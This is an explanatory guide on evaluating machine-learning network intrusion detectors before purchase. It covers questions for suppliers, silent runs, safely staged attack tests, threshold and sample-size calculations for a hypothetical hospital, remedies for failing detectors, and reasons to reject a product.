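The buyer asks which recordings the developer used to train the detector, scale its inputs and set its threshold, how old those recordings are, and which fields the detector reads. Published research seldom answers all of this. In *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection*, Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2024) reviewed 166 papers on machine-learning detectors from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 57% gave no false positive rate and 30% reported one above 1%. Dietz and colleagues call the 1% cutoff arbitrary, but on a network with 200,000 harmless flows a day, a 1% rate produces 2,000 false alarms a day. In 60% of the papers, the detector needed more than ordinary flow records, such as full packets, so the buyer should check that the site can collect what the detector reads.

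The buyer should also ask about three shortcuts that *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes: addresses that identify the test machines, recording times that separate attacks from normal traffic, and flows from one session that end up in both the training and the test data. In *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection*, Almohammadi, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on WUSTL-EHMS-2020, the recording of patient sensors. The model made no errors when it used every field, or when it used only the attacker's hardware address. Without that address, the source port and the packet number, it caught 53% of the attacks.

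If the supplier won't answer the buyer's questions but allows a trial on the site's traffic, the buyer can continue, because a poor match makes failure likely but doesn't prove it. If the supplier also refuses a trial, the buyer should stop.

### Recording local traffic and running silently

The site records several weeks of traffic at the point where the detector will sit, so that the recording includes backups, software updates and month-end jobs. Staff also check the existing tools' alarms from that period to make sure no intruder was active.

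The site should divide the recording by date. *Closing the Loop* (2026) used the first 70% of its normal traffic for training, the next part for setting alarm thresholds and the last part for testing. A buyer who doesn't retrain the detector still needs separate traffic for setting thresholds and for testing, because testing on the traffic used to set a threshold overstates the detector's performance.

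In the silent run, the detector logs its alarms while the existing tools carry on as before. Staff investigate the logged alarms and note which ones the other tools also raised. They should run a small, harmless scan on the first day to check that the detector is receiving traffic, since a disconnected one would also raise no false alarms. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) cautions that a large number of alarms is not evidence of an attack until staff know the usual rate on clean traffic.

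If most false alarms come from one known job, such as a nightly backup, the site can exclude that job and continue. It should record the exclusion, because the detector would no longer catch an intruder on the backup server. If false alarms come from all over the network, the detector needs a stricter threshold or one of the remedies below.

### Staging attacks safely

Testers then carry out the top techniques from the sector threat profile with the help of free tools. Atomic Red Team is a library of small scripts that each carry out one technique from the MITRE catalogue, and MITRE's Caldera can chain techniques into a longer attack.

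With the agreement of its staff, testers can run some of these tests on the live office network, such as copying dummy files to an outside server or opening one test computer's disk from another. Tests that could disturb a patient or a physical process belong on a separate network with spare devices of the same model, because even a port scan can crash an old medical device or controller. On that network, testers should replay recorded harmless traffic alongside the attacks, so that the detector has to tell them apart.

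The testers should work from ordinary workstations as well as their own laptops. If the detector catches an attack only from the laptop, it is probably reacting to an unfamiliar address. If the misses all involve one technique, a hand-written rule or another tool may fill the gap, but misses across every technique suggest the detector doesn't suit the network.

### Setting the threshold from staff time

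A false positive rate means little unless you know how often the detector makes a decision. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026) set an industrial detector's threshold so that 1.4% of the scores on normal traffic exceeded it. That gives about 20 false alarms a day with one decision a minute, and about 240 with one every five seconds.

They also checked how much the threshold depended on the particular traffic they recorded. They resampled the normal traffic 1,000 times and recalculated the threshold each time, using blocks of ten neighbouring windows because neighbouring windows resemble each other. A site can do the same with whole days as blocks. If the threshold varies widely, the recording is too short.

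Limiting false alarms to a very low rate takes a lot of normal traffic data. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) recorded 299 independent streams of normal web traffic, took the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the third-highest of these scores. This limits false alarms to 1% of streams if future streams resemble the recorded ones, but the paper does not claim the same rate for a working network. The same method would need at least 99,999 recorded streams to limit false alarms to 1 in 100,000 streams.

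Some developers start from recall. *BARS* (2026) chooses input features that lower the false positive rate while keeping recall above a set minimum, on the assumption that future attacks come from known families. A small team should set the number of alarms first, because alarms that nobody reads add nothing to recall. It could also rank machines by suspicion and check only the top few each day, which is close to how *GESR* (2026) evaluates a detector trained only on normal traffic. This keeps the workload constant, but analysts check harmless machines on quiet days, and a large attack may involve more machines than the list holds.

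### Listening only, and retesting

A detector that passes should first run on a copy of the traffic. The substation detector in *FDIFormer* (2026) reads from a tap on the local network, so it adds no delay to protective messages. If the site later wants the detector to block some traffic, the site needs to test separately how much harm wrong blocks would cause.

The site should retest when it adds a new type of equipment, when the supplier updates the detector, and when the daily number of alarms drifts. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection* recommends recalibrating when traffic has changed rather than at fixed intervals. A supplier's update calls for the full test, because the old results are for the old model. A detector that keeps learning after installation changes every day, so the site should ask for a way to freeze it. A harmless scan each week shows whether the sensor still works.

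### A worked plan for a regional hospital

A hypothetical hospital's new sensor would see 200,000 harmless flows a day. Its team has 40 minutes a day to investigate alarms, enough for two at 20 minutes each, so the detector's false positive rate can be at most 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, a test on 300,000 harmless flows that raises no alarms would support that limit at 95% confidence.

A similar calculation gives the number of staged attacks the hospital needs. A detector with 95% recall would catch 59 independent attacks in a row with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. If the detector catches all 59, the hospital can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95%. Catching 58 out of 58 would not be quite enough, because the probability would be 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit.

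The test is strict, because even a detector with 99% recall would miss at least one of the 59 attacks 45% of the time. The hospital can allow some missed attacks if it runs a larger test.

| Errors allowed | Staged attacks needed for 95% recall | Harmless flows needed for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 475,000 |
| 2 | 124 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 153 | 780,000 |

The organization must choose a row before testing. If it plans for 59 attacks but stages 34 more to reach 93 after the detector misses one, its confidence drops from 95% to about 92%.

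All these numbers are valid only if events are independent. The hospital would collect 300,000 flows in a day and a half, but many would be near-copies of one another. Suppose flows come in groups of 100, and the detector's errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then the number of flows divided by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 300,000 flows are equivalent to about 27,500 independent ones. This raises the limit from two false alarms a day to 22. Reaching the original limit would take about 3.3 million flows, or 16 days. Even then, the test would not cover events that did not happen in those 16 days, such as a new scanner arriving.

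The plan therefore takes longer than the minimum.

| Weeks | Work | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Record 2.8 million flows and set the threshold so that only three exceed it | The sensor picks up a harmless test scan |
| 3–6 | Run silently on 5.6 million new flows | At most ten false alarms |
| 7 | Stage 59 attacks at the same threshold | No miss |
| 8 onwards | Deploy for listening only | On average, at most two false alarms a day |

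If the flows were independent, the hospital could accept 43 false alarms in the silent run. The limit of ten is lower because the flows are grouped, and the hospital can adjust it once it sees how its own false alarms cluster.

The 59 attacks cover the steps in the hospital's profile that a network sensor has some chance of detecting.

| Technique | Where | Runs | Recall supported if the detector misses none |
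|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for machines and services | Office network, away from medical devices | 12 | 78% |
| Remote desktop with a borrowed login | Office network | 12 | 78% |
| Opening another computer's disk with an administrator's password | Office network, between test computers | 12 | 78% |
| Copying dummy patient files to an outside server | Office network | 12 | 78% |
| Encrypting dummy files on a shared drive | Test network | 11 | 76% |
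| All techniques together | | 59 | 95% |

The 95% figure applies to this mix of attacks. To support it for a single technique, the hospital would need 59 runs of that technique. The figure also excludes phishing emails and tools that run on one machine, which other software has to cover.

Independent attacks are harder to obtain than independent flows. If testers wrote five scripts and replayed them until they had 59 runs, they would have only about five independent attacks, and detecting all five would support a recall of only 55%. Testers should vary the tool, speed, time of day and machines involved, and ideally share the work among several people.

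Suppose the detector misses two of the 11 encryption runs and catches everything else. Catching 57 of 59 runs supports a recall of about 90%, so the detector fails the test. The hospital could leave encryption to software on the file server and accept the detector for the other four techniques. Catching all 48 of those runs supports a recall of 94%, but this figure is biased upward because the hospital dropped the encryption runs after seeing the failures.

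### Remedies for a detector that fails

Each remedy suits a different failure and needs something that the site may not have.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it might fix |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on local labels | Labelled attacks on the site's own network | Missed attacks |
| Merging public datasets | Recordings with comparable fields | Missing attack types |
| Learning only local normal traffic | Weeks of clean recordings | False alarms on unusual equipment |
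| Federated training | Partner sites and a coordinator | Too little data at each site |
| Synthetic traffic | A good real recording to imitate | Data that the owner cannot share |
| Pretrained traffic and language models | Large models and the hardware to run them | Too few labels |
| Hand-written rules | Staff who know the equipment | Specific, known gaps |

**Retraining on local labels** greatly improved two of Hakim and colleagues' four models, but even the better one, the decision tree, needed 14,805 local records to reach an F1 of 0.64. Campos adds that frequent retraining creates work and brings little if the new data are as narrow as the old. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs fewer examples. It trains a neural network to place flows of the same class closer together than flows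 of different classes, then labels a new flow by its nearest neighbours. With ten examples of each attack it matched leading methods, and with 20 or more it beat them in most tests. The tests used CICIDS2017 and a rebuilt version of the same recording, so they do not show that ten examples are enough to adapt a detector trained elsewhere. A hospital could get ten examples of each attack from testers, but would need new attacks for the acceptance test.

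**Merging datasets** helps less than published scores suggest. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) converted five recordings, including CICIDS2017 and Edge-IIoTset, to 46 common fields. Its model reached an F1 of 0.83 when all five were in the training data, but averaged 0.56 when each recording in turn was left out of training and used for testing. About 43% of the records were attacks, so flagging everything would have scored 0.60. The model did flag everything on two of the left-out recordings. On one of these, N-BaIoT, a recording of infected connected devices, it usually scored attacks higher than harmless traffic, so a different threshold might have helped. On CICIDS2017 it usually scored harmless traffic higher, and its alarms were clearly better than chance only on Edge-IIoTset. The paper concludes that a new network requires local fine-tuning or other adaptation. Coverage scores also need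 caution, because merging can add attack types, as in the 92% coverage calculated for the energy sector, without producing a detector that works elsewhere.

**Learning only local normal traffic** removes the mismatch in normal behaviour between networks. The detector in *Closing the Loop* groups windows of normal traffic from connected devices and flags any window too far from every group. It wrongly flagged 2.92% of normal windows that it had not trained on. That rate would be far too high in a hospital, because the system automatically disconnects flagged devices. The researchers had also capped the number of groups at seven, the number of traffic types their generator produced. Without the cap, the false positive rate on the training data rose from 2.15% to 4.78%, and operators of a real site don't know the right number of groups. Wilkie and colleagues consider the false positive rates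 of such detectors too high for practical use. A strict threshold can bring the false positive rate down, but the site then has to use the staged attacks to measure how much recall is left.

**Federated training** lets several sites build one detector without pooling their traffic. Each site trains a model on its own data and sends it to a coordinator, which combines the models. Almohammadi and colleagues divided WUSTL-EHMS-2020 among five simulated hospitals with different shares of attacks. Models trained at a single hospital caught 63% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless records. The federated model caught 53% and wrongly flagged 0.7%, close to the results of a model trained on all the data together. When all five hospitals had the same mix of attacks, federated training brought no gain.

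Federation did not help with the hardest attacks, and the combined model missed 84% of spoofing. All five hospitals were parts of one laboratory recording, so the experiment did not test what happens when hospitals have different equipment. *FedLC-Trans* reports 99.1% accuracy on the same dataset, against about 94% for Almohammadi and colleagues. The precautions listed in its abstract do not include removing the attacker's address, so a buyer should ask whether it was removed before comparing the two.

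Federation across different networks has given mixed results. In *Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks*, Bilal, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) trained models across three recordings of connected devices and got an F1 of 88% to 90% on each. Their models trained on a single recording had done much worse on the others. The joint model had trained on data from every network it faced in the test, so the gain is a reason to join a federation but not to buy a detector that one has trained. The partners must also trust the coordinator, because the models they send can leak information about their data. *Federated Spatiotemporal Graph Learning for Passive Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2025) reports results for each participant as well as the average, and a power company should ask for its own figure.

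**Synthetic traffic** is more useful for protecting privacy than for correcting a mismatch between a public dataset and an organization's threats. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model trained on artificial records scored an F1 of 0.96 on real CICIDS2017 traffic, compared with 0.97 for one trained on real records. A model trained on a mixture of the two scored 0.87, which the researchers attribute to changed proportions of attack and harmless records. The artificial records imitated the same dataset used for testing, so to do the same, a hospital would first need good recordings of its own traffic, including attacks.

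**Pretrained models** learn general patterns from large amounts of data before they see any labelled attacks. *NetVAD* (2026) combines such a model with training on normal traffic alone and removes identifiers such as addresses. It criticises earlier tests for averaging over all possible thresholds, which hides how a detector performs at a threshold that a security team could use. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* uses three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size of a small language model. Its method returns a set of possible labels, large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. On one dataset the set usually held a single label. On CICIDS2018 and a recording of connected devices, the models often ranked the right label low, so the sets grew. When a set contains both "harmless" and "attack", the analyst has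 to decide. Lenz and colleagues tried a language model on industrial data, and it raised alarms almost constantly on most of a water plant.

**Hand-written rules** need no attack data. On Sherlock's simulated grid, SIMPLE's limits on each reading did about as well as a more elaborate detector. That test used hindsight about maintenance, but engineers can provide the same information by entering planned work. A hospital could write a rule that no infusion pump starts a remote desktop session. Such a rule will not catch attacks nobody anticipated, but staff can test it in an afternoon and know exactly what it covers.

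None of these results comes from a working hospital, bank, ministry or power company. A buyer who gets too many false alarms should first try a stricter threshold, then a detector trained on local normal traffic. Rules are the cheapest fix for a few known gaps in detection. Buyers should try merged or synthetic data last, because nobody has shown that either helps on a network that contributed no data.

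### A poor match as one layer among others

A detector that fails the 95% test can still be worth keeping. One trained on office traffic may be useless for protecting infusion pumps but still recognise a port scan in a hospital, and a scan can be the first visible sign of an intruder who will stay for weeks. If the detector only monitors traffic and staff have time to review its alarms, a low recall has little downside beyond the detector's price.

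The new detector's value depends on what it adds to the existing tools. Suppose the existing tools catch 35 of the 59 staged attacks and the new detector catches 30. If 20 of those are the same attacks, the two together catch 45. If 28 are the same, they catch 37, and the new detector has added only two. Tools that look for noisy traffic tend to catch many of the same attacks, so multiplying their miss rates would usually overstate the gain. The hospital should run the existing tools during the staged attacks too and count how many attacks only the new detector catches.

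The hospital should then compare the detector's benefit with other uses of the staff time it takes. Forty minutes a day is about 240 hours a year, which might do more good if staff spent it closing unused remote logins. The hospital should also list the techniques the detector missed and keep another defence against each.

### When to refuse

A buyer should refuse a detector, or send it back for changes, in any of these cases:

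- No threshold keeps the false alarms within staff time and still adds attacks that the existing tools miss, even after a remedy.
- The supplier will neither describe the training data nor allow a trial on local traffic.
- The detector stops catching staged attacks when testers change only the address they work from.
- The supplier changes the model without notice, so that no test result stays valid.
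- The product has to sit in the path of patient alarms or protective messages in order to work.
- The budget pays for the detector by cutting network segmentation, a second login factor or the staff who would answer its alarms.

If the hospital rejects the detector at the end of the silent run, it can still keep the sensor and store its flow records, which will help investigators reconstruct an attack. It can also use the staged attacks and the weeks of normal traffic to test the next product.
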